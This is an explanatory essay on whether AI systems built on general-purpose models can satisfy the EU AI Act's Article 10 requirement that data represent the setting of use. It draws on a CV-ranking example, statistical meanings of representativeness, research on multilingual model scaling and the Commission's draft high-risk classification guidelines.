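# Can general-purpose AI models meet requirements that data represent the setting of use?

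## What the law asks of data, and why general-purpose models seem to fail it

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, regulates AI products according to the risk they pose. For high-risk products, Article 10 requires data that suit the people and places the product will serve. General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, learn from large amounts of text, images and code that their developers gather with no single place or task in mind. It is unclear whether a product built on such a model can meet Article 10.

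Suppose a software company sells employers in Portugal and Finland a tool for ranking job applicants. The company didn't train its own model, but pays for access to a general-purpose model trained by another firm. An employer in Porto uploads a job description and two hundred CVs. The tool passes them to the model with instructions on what counts as a good match, and the employer gets back a ranked list. An employer in Tampere does the same with CVs in Finnish and a few in Swedish, the country's other official language. Nobody at the software company knows how many Portuguese or Finnish CVs the model's training data included, if any.

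The example is close to one that researchers have worked through with a bank. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment system that uses another firm's general-purpose model at several stages, without further training. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores each applicant against the job and draws up a shortlist. A human recruiter makes the final decision. The researchers chose this abstract design as a stress test, to show what a company must prove under the Act when it did not make the central component.

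### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system. According to *Recital 97*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles.) In the example, the system consists of the model, the software company's instructions, its upload page and the screen that displays the ranking.

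The tool involves three kinds of organisation. The firm that trained the model is the model developer. The software company is the system provider, because it builds the tool and markets it under its own name. The employers in Porto and Tampere are deployers, because they use the tool in their work. The Act's own terms overlap more. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* use "provider" for both the model developer and the system provider, and "downstream provider" for a company that integrates a model, its own or someone else's, into a system.

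A ranking tool of this sort is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. This holds even when a person controls the result. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives the example of a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who can override it, and classes it as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Software that only organises the contents of CVs into a searchable database is not high-risk, because that is a narrow procedural task.

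Article 10 covers training, validation and test data. Training data are the examples used to set a system's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. Developers use validation data to check the trained system and to adjust settings that training does not determine, so that the system neither memorises its examples nor misses the pattern in them. They use test data to check performance independently before the system goes on sale. The software company in the example might hold a few hundred old applications with recruiters' verdicts and use these as test data, but the model developer holds the training data.

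### The text of Article 10(3) and 10(4)

The requirement appears in two paragraphs, both of which qualify it. In the consolidated text, paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 10* sets four standards for training, validation and test data. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and they must be as complete and error-free as the provider can make them. The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" most naturally applies to all of these standards. The data are therefore judged against the use that the system provider states for the product, including its context and conditions, and not against the world at large. *Article 10* gives no figure for how representative the data must be.

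The second sentence of paragraph 3 requires data sets to have "appropriate statistical properties", including, "where applicable", for the persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. For the ranking tool, these are applicants for jobs with Portuguese and Finnish employers, including older people, people with disabilities and people with foreign diplomas. The third sentence allows a provider to meet these standards with each data set on its own or with several combined.

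Paragraph 4 requires data sets to "take into account" what is particular to the specific "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. This duty is also qualified, applying only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". In the example, the geographical setting is two national labour markets, and the contextual setting is hiring, with its job titles, diplomas and legal limits on what an employer may consider. The behavioural setting would include how applicants in each country present themselves on paper. The functional setting is ranking, which requires finer distinctions between people than checking minimum qualifications does.

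*Recital 67* gives the reasons for the rule. High-risk systems should work safely and as their providers intend, and they should not become a source of unlawful discrimination. The recital emphasizes historical data, which can contain old biases, and feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs. For instance, if a ranking tool places Swedish-speaking applicants too low, the employer hires fewer of them, and the tool then has fewer of them to learn from in next year's records of successful employees.

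A system provider would have to turn these clauses into questions that its engineers can answer. Punzi and colleagues did this for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its annex on technical documentation, and produced 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Under Article 10 they ask which languages the system supports for CVs and job descriptions, how any translation is done and how the provider verified its quality, and whether the test data represent the real context of use. The software company could answer all of these questions about its own test data, but would struggle to answer them about the data used to train the model.

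### What is in force

Article 10 does not yet bind the software company. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026, Official Journal of the European Union). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

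Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the amending law. The implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union, which publishes the authentic text, lists the Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

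The amendment did not change paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 10. It replaced paragraphs 1 and 6 and deleted paragraph 5, which permitted the processing of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. That permission is now in a separate Article 4a. The postponement therefore delayed the representativeness requirement without changing its content.

The lawmakers' main reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management, so no harmonised standard yet specifies how much representation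 is sufficient.

The rules also exempt high-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended text leaves open whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one is a significant design change, which matters in practice to any company that rents its model.

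Models themselves fall under a different part of the Act, Chapter V, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers must document the model, inform system providers about it, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They do not have to make the training data representative of any place or population. A developer that sells its own ranking tool must meet both sets of rules, but the developer in the example sells only access to the model, so it has no duty to make its training data representative. The company that has such a duty for its tool does not hold the model's training data.

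### The impossibility argument

From this arrangement one can build an argument that general-purpose models can never satisfy a data rule tied to the setting of use. Call it the impossibility argument. It has five premises:

1. Article 10 demands data that match the specific setting in which a system will operate.
2. A general-purpose model has no specific setting.
3. The demand reaches the model's training data.
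4. No single training set serves every setting well.
5. The people who know the setting can neither see nor change the model's training data.

The conclusion is that a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model cannot comply with Article 10.

Paragraph 4 is the main support for the first premise, and the Act's explanatory text adds to it. Under *Recital 122*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a provider that has trained and tested its system on data reflecting the specific setting of use should be presumed to comply with the relevant data measure. The lawmakers evidently had in mind a system trained for a known place and task.

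The second premise rests on the definition of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's text of the Act defines such a model by its "significant generality", its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks and its capacity to form part of many different systems. When the developer gathers the data, the tool for Porto and Tampere may not even have been planned. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a related mismatch in the Act's treatment of personal data. It argues that Article 10 assumes someone collects such data at identifiable moments and for defined purposes, which fits poorly with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and take in new data as they work.

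Defenders of the third premise can point to Article 10(1), which requires providers of high-risk systems that use model training to develop them with training, validation and test data of the required quality. Any ability the ranking tool has to read a Finnish CV comes from the model's training, so it would be odd if the rule did not cover that training. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) supports them by concluding that the data duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the same whether or not the system is built on a general-purpose model. Extending those duties to the model's own training data is an inference, and a contestable one, because Article 10(6) applies the rule only to test data when a provider develops a system without training a model.

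An example with invented figures shows why the fourth premise is appealing. Suppose the Portuguese employers receive 95% of their applications in Portuguese and 5% in English, while the Finnish employers receive 80% in Finnish, 10% in Swedish and 10% in English. A training set drawn equally from both countries is 47.5% Portuguese, 40% Finnish, 7.5% English and 5% Swedish, which matches neither country. Adding another country would change the proportions again, and a general-purpose model also has to serve hospitals, schools and courts. But this arithmetic covers only proportions, and the premise is also that a model trained on the pooled data will perform worse in some of the settings it serves, which only measurement can establish.

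Much of the evidence for the fifth premise comes from Punzi and colleagues. The Act entitles a system provider to fairly general information about a model and the origin of its data, subject to the developer's trade secrets. Only public authorities receive the detailed account of how and why the developer trained the model as it did. Developers also have the data sets, the computing power and the stronger bargaining position. Yet the system provider is still legally responsible for showing that its product conforms. The employer in Tampere, who knows most about Finnish applicants, is even further removed from the training data than the provider.

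The first and third premises together imply that the model's training data must suit Portuguese and Finnish hiring. The second and fourth are meant to show that the data do not suit it, or do so only by luck. The fifth rules out the obvious fix, in which the software company inspects the data and supplies what is missing.

The fourth premise alone supports a weaker conclusion than the one stated. If no training set serves every setting well, some high-risk uses of a given model must fail, but a use could still pass if the data happened to cover its setting. The tool might then be lawful in Portugal and unlawful in Finland. To rule out every use, the argument must rely on the second premise and hold that data gathered for no particular setting cannot count as representative of one, however closely they fit. On that stronger version, the software company could not lawfully bring a new ranking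 tool to market in either country from 2 December 2027, no matter how well it ranked the applicants.

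## What it means for data to represent a setting

The first and fourth premises of the impossibility argument depend on what "representative" means. If representative data must have the same proportions as each setting, no single training set can represent both Portuguese and Finnish hiring. If it only needs to include enough examples of everything that matters in each setting, one training set might represent both. Article 10 does not define the word, whose meaning has been disputed for more than a century.

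### Miniature, coverage and fitness for an inference

In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the head of Norway's statistical office, proposed that governments could study part of a population instead of counting all of it. According to *The First Controversy*, a history on Statistics Canada's website, Kiaer wanted the chosen part to be a miniature of the whole, and called this the "representative method". The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller later wrote four papers on how the term had come to be used, including *Representative Sampling, III* (1979) and *Representative Sampling, IV* (1980).

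*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six uses of the word "representative" that Kruskal and Mosteller found. Some writers used it only to praise their data. Others meant that nothing had skewed the selection, that the sample was a miniature of the population, that it consisted of typical cases, or that it covered the population's variety. Still others used the word as a placeholder for a sampling method they described later. For collections of text alone, Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) count ten meanings.

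Three meanings matter most for Article 10. The first is a miniature, in which each group has the same share of the data as of the population. In the invented figures used earlier, 10% of applications to Finnish employers are in Swedish, so 10% of the applications in a miniature would be too. The second is coverage, which requires only that each relevant group appear often enough, whatever its share. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard liken a miniature to a model train set and coverage to Noah's ark.

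The third meaning is that the data are fit for a given inference. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace it to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. On this view, researchers may sample some groups more heavily than others, as long as they know the sampling rates and correct for them afterwards.

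Suppose the software company wants to know how often its tool misjudges applications to Finnish employers, and can pay recruiters to check 500 of them. A miniature would include 50 applications in Swedish. If the tool misjudges 10% of Swedish applications, the estimate of that rate would have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 4.2 percentage points. A sample with 250 Swedish applications would be a poor miniature of Finnish hiring, but it would measure the tool's performance on Swedish applications much better, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The company could still work out the overall error rate by giving the Swedish applications a weight of 10%, their share of all applications.

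### Why no data set is a miniature of everything

Chasalow and Levy describe a "universal representativeness ideal", in which a sample matches its population on every variable at once. They consider it impossible. Nobody can check every variable, and the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables. Moreover, if the population contains a perfect miniature of itself, the miniature should contain a smaller one, and so on until the smallest is too small to represent anything.

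The number of groups to match grows quickly as characteristics are added. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard drew miniature samples from US census data, they matched only age, sex and race, but three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories already made 54 groups. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics would make more than a million groups, far more than the 31,306 people in each of their samples. The 2021 *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* also points out that nobody can show a sample to be representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. The software company, for example, can't know the full make-up of next year's applicants in Porto.

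The proportions in different settings also conflict, as the Portuguese and Finnish figures showed, so the fourth premise is true in the miniature sense. But this conflict has little to do with whether a model is general-purpose. A small model trained only on job applications would fail the same test if its provider sold it in two countries, and it would fail even in one country if its data had to match the population on enough characteristics.

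The wording of Article 10 doesn't require data to have the same proportions as the setting of use, and an interpretation that no product could satisfy is unlikely to be right. Paragraphs 3 and 4 do not mention proportions, and what counts as "sufficiently representative" depends on the use. This fits coverage and fitness for an inference better than it fits the idea of data as a miniature of the setting. The first premise is therefore right that Article 10 ties data to a setting, but it goes too far if "match" means having the same proportions.

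Researchers who build data sets for machine learning also tend to aim for coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced data sets at one leading conference in 2021 and 32 at another. Coverage appeared in 61% of the papers from the first conference and 84% from the second, while the miniature appeared in 14% and 31%.

Choosing data for coverage can make a model less accurate on average, as the same researchers showed with the census data. They trained simple models to predict the incomes of Californians on either a miniature sample or one of two samples chosen for variety. The miniature gave an average squared error of 0.7915, almost as good as the 0.7912 from a data set five times as large. The sample that most strongly favoured unusual people gave 0.8321, about 5% worse than the miniature, and the other gave 0.7989, about 1% worse.

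However, the predictions depended less on race among people with the same actual income. The disparity between white and Native American people, who made up 0.9% of the data, fell from 0.0017 with the miniature to 0.0010 and 0.0015. The models were linear, so they had little room to fit different groups separately. A more flexible model might lose less with the same variety.

### Two ways in which settings differ

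Proportions still matter because, as Chasalow and Levy explain, machine learning from labelled examples normally relies on the assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. If future cases differ in distribution, a model can do well in testing but badly in use.

Write x for an input, such as a CV and a job description, and y for the right answer, such as whether the applicant should be shortlisted. The distribution of cases in a setting is then

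P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be right for that input. Two settings can differ in either factor.

If only P(x) differs, the same inputs occur in both settings but at different rates. Finnish employers see many more CVs in Swedish than Portuguese employers do, but a given Swedish CV may describe an equally good nurse in both places. If P(y | x) differs, the same input has a different right answer in each setting. Suppose a three-year engineering degree qualifies an applicant for a certain post in Portugal but not in Finland. The same CV should then rank high in Porto and low in Tampere. Adding data can make up for rare inputs but cannot by itself resolve these conflicting answers.

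### When the inputs differ in frequency

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a model's error on one group depends on the make-up of its training data. The groups can equally be settings. For a group g,

error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ.

- n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the number from all groups together.
- σ² / n_g^p is the part of the error that only the group's own examples reduce. The size of σ determines how large this part is, and the exponent p how quickly it shrinks.
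- τ² / n^q is the part that examples from any group reduce, with τ and q playing the same roles.
- δ is the error that remains however much data the developer collects.

If a developer trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero, because other groups' data contribute nothing. If group membership is irrelevant to the task, σ is zero and only the total amount of data matters. Most cases fall in between.

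As an example, we can keep only the first term and set the error to 10/√n, where n now counts the examples from one setting. A developer with 990,000 examples from setting A and 10,000 from setting B would have an error of about 1.0% in A and 10% in B. If the developer raised B's share to 10% while keeping the total fixed, B's error would fall to 3.2% and A's would rise only to 1.05%.

| B's share of the training data | Error in A | Error in B | Average error if B is 1% of use |
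|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (proportional) | 1.01% | 10.0% | 1.09% |
| 4.5% | 1.02% | 4.7% | 1.06% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 3.2% | 1.08% |
| 50% | 1.41% | 1.4% | 1.41% |

The change barely raises A's error because A's error curve is nearly flat after 900,000 examples, while B is still on the steep part of its curve. Proportional data therefore serve the small setting badly and benefit the large one very little.

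Proportional shares are not even best for the average user. Rolf and colleagues proved that, if their formula holds with the same exponents for every group, average error is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. In the example, p is one half and σ is the same for both settings, so even a developer who cares only about average error should give B about 4.5% of the data, more than four times its 1% share of use.

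How far this applies to real data depends on the exponent. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five data sets. In one, where the task was to tell from a picture whether an animal or vehicle moves by air or by land, the exponents were 0.47 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 (a square root) in the example. In the other four, which included skin images, book reviews and census records, the exponents for a group's own data ranged from about 0.02 to 0.21. Ten times as much data from a group removes 68% of the error in the first term if the exponent is 0.5, 37% if it is 0.2, and less than 5% if it is 0.02. In most of these data sets, the total amount of data also had a marked effect, so other groups' examples partly made up for a small group's lack of its own.

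The fitted values were also unstable, and Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with such curves in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They trained partly trained models further on mixes in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100%. With chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the further training included any. With images of skin lesions, accuracy on one source of images was almost 10% lower when the training mix included none from that source.

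A group's scarcity in the earlier training data did not reliably predict whether adding more of its data would help. A better predictor was how separately the model represented the two groups internally. The more separate they were, the more each group needed examples of its own. Alloula and colleagues studied fairly small classifiers, but their result casts doubt on applying Article 10 by counting examples. The number of Finnish CVs in a model's training data, whether high or low, would be weak evidence of how well the model ranks them.

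Adding training data can also make a model worse. The skin images that Rolf and colleagues used came from several medical studies. The largest study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images and contained only benign lesions. When they left it out, the model got better at recognising malignant lesions in images from the other studies. Its score rose from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This gives some support to the fourth premise, since pooling the data made the model worse for the remaining studies. One possible reason is that the share of malignant cases differed so much between the studies.

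### When the same input has different right answers

Suppose that, for one kind of application, the right answer is "yes" in 90% of cases in setting A and 20% in setting B. A developer trains a model on an equal mix of examples from the two settings, with nothing to indicate which setting each example came from. In the mix, "yes" is right 55% of the time. The model does best on its training data by always answering "yes", which makes it right in 90% of cases in A and 20% in B.

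Changing the mix of examples from A and B does not solve the problem. As long as B supplies less than four sevenths of the examples, "yes" is still the more common answer and the model's scores stay the same. Above that share, the model switches to "no", which is right in 10% of cases in A and 80% in B. A model that reports probabilities does no better, because "55% likely" is wrong in both settings. More data does not help either, because this error belongs to δ in the formula of Rolf and colleagues.

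If the developer adds the name of the setting to each training example, and the user supplies it with each application, the model learns to answer "yes" in A and "no" in B. It is then right in 90% of cases in A and 80% in B. The training examples are otherwise the same as before, in the same proportions. But because the setting is now part of the input, examples from A and B no longer have conflicting answers for the same input.

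The model still needs examples from B to learn that B is different, though perhaps not many. Rolf and colleagues consider a case where two groups share every relationship between the inputs and the answer except for a constant that is higher in one group. The expected error for a group with n_g examples is roughly the unavoidable noise multiplied by 1 + 1/n_g, plus a term that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. The model can learn the shared relationships from both groups' data and needs a group's own examples only to learn its constant. In the yes-or-no example, 25 cases from B would be enough to show that "no" is the more common answer, with less than one chance in a thousand of a misleading result.

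Real tasks have many kinds of input, and settings may differ by more than one constant. Rolf and colleagues also found that giving a model the group label could make it perform worse for groups with very few examples, probably because it had too little data to learn how those groups differed. So telling a model its setting works only if the training data cover that setting or the model can learn the difference another way. The input often reveals the setting without a label, as a CV in Finnish does. A CV in English sent to Tampere may not, and then the system provider would have to state the country in its instructions to the model.

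The two examples show that the fourth premise is true of miniatures, since no data set has the proportions of every setting. It is also true of any model that must give the same answer everywhere to questions whose right answers differ between settings. It is not true in general of coverage. For any finite list of settings, it is mathematically possible for one training set to contain enough examples of each, and for one model to use them well if it can tell which setting it is in and is large enough to learn them all.

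### What many languages cost one model

The 10/√n example left out model size. A's error depended only on the number of examples from A, as if a model could learn any number of settings without interference between them. Researchers have studied this assumption most with languages, which are only one part of a setting but can be counted and added one at a time.

The early evidence was discouraging. According to *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026), Conneau and colleagues described a "curse of multilinguality" in 2020. As they added languages to a model of fixed size, performance at first improved in languages with little text, because the model could use what it had learned from the others. Beyond a certain number of languages, performance in each one began to fall because they all had to share the same parameters.

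Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the trade-off in a study of 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and fitted the formula

loss = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β.

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text per language. L∞ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. The exponent φ was 0.11, so each added language slightly increases the loss unless the model grows. ψ was −0.04, so each added language also slightly reduces how much text the others need.

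From this they calculated what it takes to serve four times as many languages without losing quality in any of them. The model must be 1.4 times as large and trained on 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training it takes about 3.8 times as much computation. This is close to what it would take to train four separate models, each serving a quarter of the languages, so sharing one model saves little computation.

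A model's performance in one language also depends on which other languages it is trained on. Longpre and colleagues estimated how training on one language affects performance in another for 1,444 pairings. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and languages with the same script interfered with each other less than those with different scripts. Urdu and Pashto had a clearly negative effect with every other language considered.

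In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found that adding languages did almost no harm to a model's performance. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text, 40% of it English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language kept its natural share of the remaining text, the loss on English text was 2.678 whether there were 25 other languages or 400. The average loss on the other languages stayed about the same.

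The difference comes at least partly from how the researchers sampled the languages. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal amount of text. When languages keep their natural shares of the text, the 400th language contributes so little that it hardly competes with the rest. When Foroutan and colleagues increased the share of the smaller languages, the loss in English rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the average loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. They attribute these increases to models' limited capacity and to the poor quality of much of the text available in small languages.

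That qualifies the claim that coverage is easy to achieve. In the 10/√n example, B's extra 90,000 examples were as good as the first 10,000, but for a small language, extra text may be noisy, or the developer may have to repeat text it already has.

Most of the other evidence also points to model size. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) concerns models that turn informal spellings into standard ones. When model size was fixed, the decline reached about 40% at twelve languages even though each added language increased the total amount of data, so more data did not compensate for the model's limited capacity. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loss in models that process text as images, and a larger model more than made up for it on all five benchmarks.

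In theory, adding languages need not take much extra room. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so each doubling of that number adds the same fixed amount. The models tested in the paper still got worse as languages were added, so current training methods fall short of what is possible. The problem nearly disappears at later stages of training. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), adding languages generally improved performance or left it unchanged, and the only clear decline was a slight one on a single task in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

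Developers can also add capacity without increasing the computation for each piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each piece of text. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained small models on either 12 or 200 languages, with the same amount of text per language, and compared their loss on the 12 languages they shared. Without separate experts, moving to 200 languages raised the loss by 0.0796. With 32 experts, it raised the loss by 0.0135, an 83% smaller increase.

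However, averages hid declines in individual languages. When Dag and colleagues extended a model from 50 languages to 200, it took 1.92 times the original computation to return the average loss on the first 50 to its old level, but the model was still worse than before in 32 of them. Getting a model that was at least as good in all 50 took 2.32 times the original computation. A developer could therefore add 150 languages, truthfully report that average quality was unchanged, and still give the employer in Tampere a model that is worse at Finnish than the previous one.

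## Which settings count when a model is offered for every use

One training set can in principle cover any finite list of settings, but someone has to draw up the list. The second premise of the impossibility argument is that nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, because it has no specific setting. That is true of the model, but Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, and a system has a purpose that its provider states or implies when selling it.

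### How the provider's purpose fixes the setting

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents are the evidence for that intention. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose.

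According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk and, if it is, whether it meets the Act's requirements, including those on data.

The software company in the recruitment example therefore partly sets its own standard. If it offers the tool only for nursing jobs in Finland, its data don't have to suit construction jobs or Portuguese employers. But it can't choose what Finnish nursing recruitment is like. Some applicants will write in Swedish and some will have trained abroad, whether or not the company mentions them.

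The company also can't wait to see which employers subscribe and then describe the system's purpose to match. A provider must assess the intended use before it puts the system on the market, and the European Commission adds that a system can be high-risk even if nobody is using it yet.

This answers the plain version of the second premise. The stronger version, which rules out data gathered for no particular setting, has little support in the text of Article 10. Under that article, data are assessed against the system's purpose, whatever their collectors had in mind. Article 10 also requires providers to consider the purpose for which any personal data were originally collected, which implies that some providers will reuse data from elsewhere.

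### Systems offered for everything

Some AI systems are as general as the models inside them. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and summarises reports is itself an AI system, and its provider may describe it as suitable for almost any use.

Under the draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, a system's purpose will be "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

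Commentators differ on how far this goes. Smith (2026) takes the broad view stated in his title, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* is slightly more cautious. It treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider has not expressly and consistently excluded high-risk uses and those uses are reasonably foreseeable. Smith's reading is closer to the text of the draft guidelines, because their phrase "in particular" makes foreseeability the main case rather than a strict condition. The two readings will seldom lead to different results in practice, since anyone who sells a capable chatbot can foresee that employers will use it to screen CVs.

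Whether a system is high-risk depends on how it is used, however, not just on what it can do. The European Commission gives the example of software for evaluating tenders. The software is high-risk if in practice it selects or evaluates a self-employed bidder instead of the proposal, but not merely because it could in theory evaluate a bid from a self-employed person.

The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The text was still a draft in September, when the European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) analysed its treatment of elections. Accounts of the timetable conflict. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with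 high risk AI finally published* gives no formal adoption date and mentions only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules apply. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has committed to adopting the final version by the end of 2026.

The draft also covers only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements themselves. It is therefore an inference that a provider who claims every use needs suitable data for every use. The inference is strong, because the same definition of intended purpose governs both classification and the requirements, and it would be odd for a use to count as intended for one but not the other.

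The resulting duty would cover 675 combinations of use and country, because the draft covers 25 high-risk uses from Annex III (counting critical infrastructure as one) and there are 27 member states. The uses include marking exams, scoring credit, sorting emergency calls and examining asylum applications. Dividing countries by language would add more combinations. No provider is likely to assemble evidence for all of them. A chatbot's provider can avoid most of this work by stating clearly and consistently which uses the chatbot is not intended for.

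None of this applies to a developer that sells only access to a model. Article 3(12) defines the purpose of a system, and the developer in the recruitment example leaves customers to build the system. The second premise is therefore true of models, but that does not make it true of the systems that Article 10 regulates. It can still support the impossibility argument if Article 10 requires the model's own training data to suit the system's purpose, which the third premise asserts.

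### When the ban and the examples disagree

A chatbot's terms of service might forbid its use in recruitment while a video on its website shows a manager uploading forty CVs and asking for the best five. Under the draft, the chatbot would still be high-risk because the video promotes the use that the terms forbid. Its data would therefore have to suit hiring.

Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, advises providers in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) not to promote high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system. The chatbot's provider could replace the video with one that shows an applicant improving their own CV. The European Commission does not count such a tool as a recruitment system if only the applicant sees its advice, even though that advice may affect who gets the job.

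It is less clear whether the chatbot must also refuse to rank CVs. The general principles concern how the provider describes the system, but on elections the Commission looks at how the system behaves. It exempts general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that declines to give voting advice or provides only neutral facts about the vote. By analogy, a provider whose chatbot ranks CVs for anyone who asks would have a weaker claim that it never intended that use.

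### When a customer changes the purpose

Now suppose the provider has consistently excluded recruitment. The employer in Tampere subscribes anyway, writes instructions for ranking applicants and connects the chatbot to its recruitment inbox.

Article 25(1) of the Act gives another company the duties of a provider when it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, when it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk, or when it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool does the last of these, and would then have to show that the data suit its own hiring.

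The employer's position depends on how the chatbot's provider described its purpose. If the provider had offered the chatbot for every use, that purpose would already have included ranking applicants, so the employer would not have changed it and would normally have remained a deployer. By narrowing its claims, the provider passes the duty to any customer who goes beyond them. The setting then shrinks from everyone in Europe who looks for work to one employer's applicants.

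Horion, a lawyer quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that providers classify their own systems and that their decisions can affect other companies that later modify or rebrand the product.

Casual use is harder to classify. A recruiter who once pastes three CVs into the chatbot, against its terms, may only have misused it. If she does so for every vacancy, with saved instructions and her manager's approval, her use looks more like a new purpose. The draft doesn't specify how to distinguish the two, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

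### How finely to divide a setting

Most system providers will name a use and a market, and then have to decide what counts as one setting. If the software company sells its ranking tool in all 27 member states, the geographical setting in Article 10(4) could be the Union, a country, a region or a single employer, because the Article does not specify which. The European Commission treats classification as uniform, so a system that is high-risk in Portugal is also high-risk in Finland. But the same data can suit one country and not the other, so uniform classification does not make the Union one setting for data.

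The choice greatly affects how many test applications recruiters must check. If the company wants 250 for every setting, as it had for Swedish in the earlier example, the number grows as follows.

| What counts as one setting | Number of settings | Applications to check |
|---|---|---|
| The Union | 1 | 250 |
| A country | 27 | 6,750 |
| A region, with ten per country | 270 | 67,500 |
| An employer, with 1,000 customers | 1,000 | 250,000 |

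Treating the Union as one setting requires less testing but can hide a failure. If the tool misjudges 5% of applications in 26 countries and 30% in the remaining one, and each country supplies the same number of test cases, the overall error rate is only 5.9%. At the other extreme, the company could not test the tool separately for each employer, because many small employers will never receive 250 applications.

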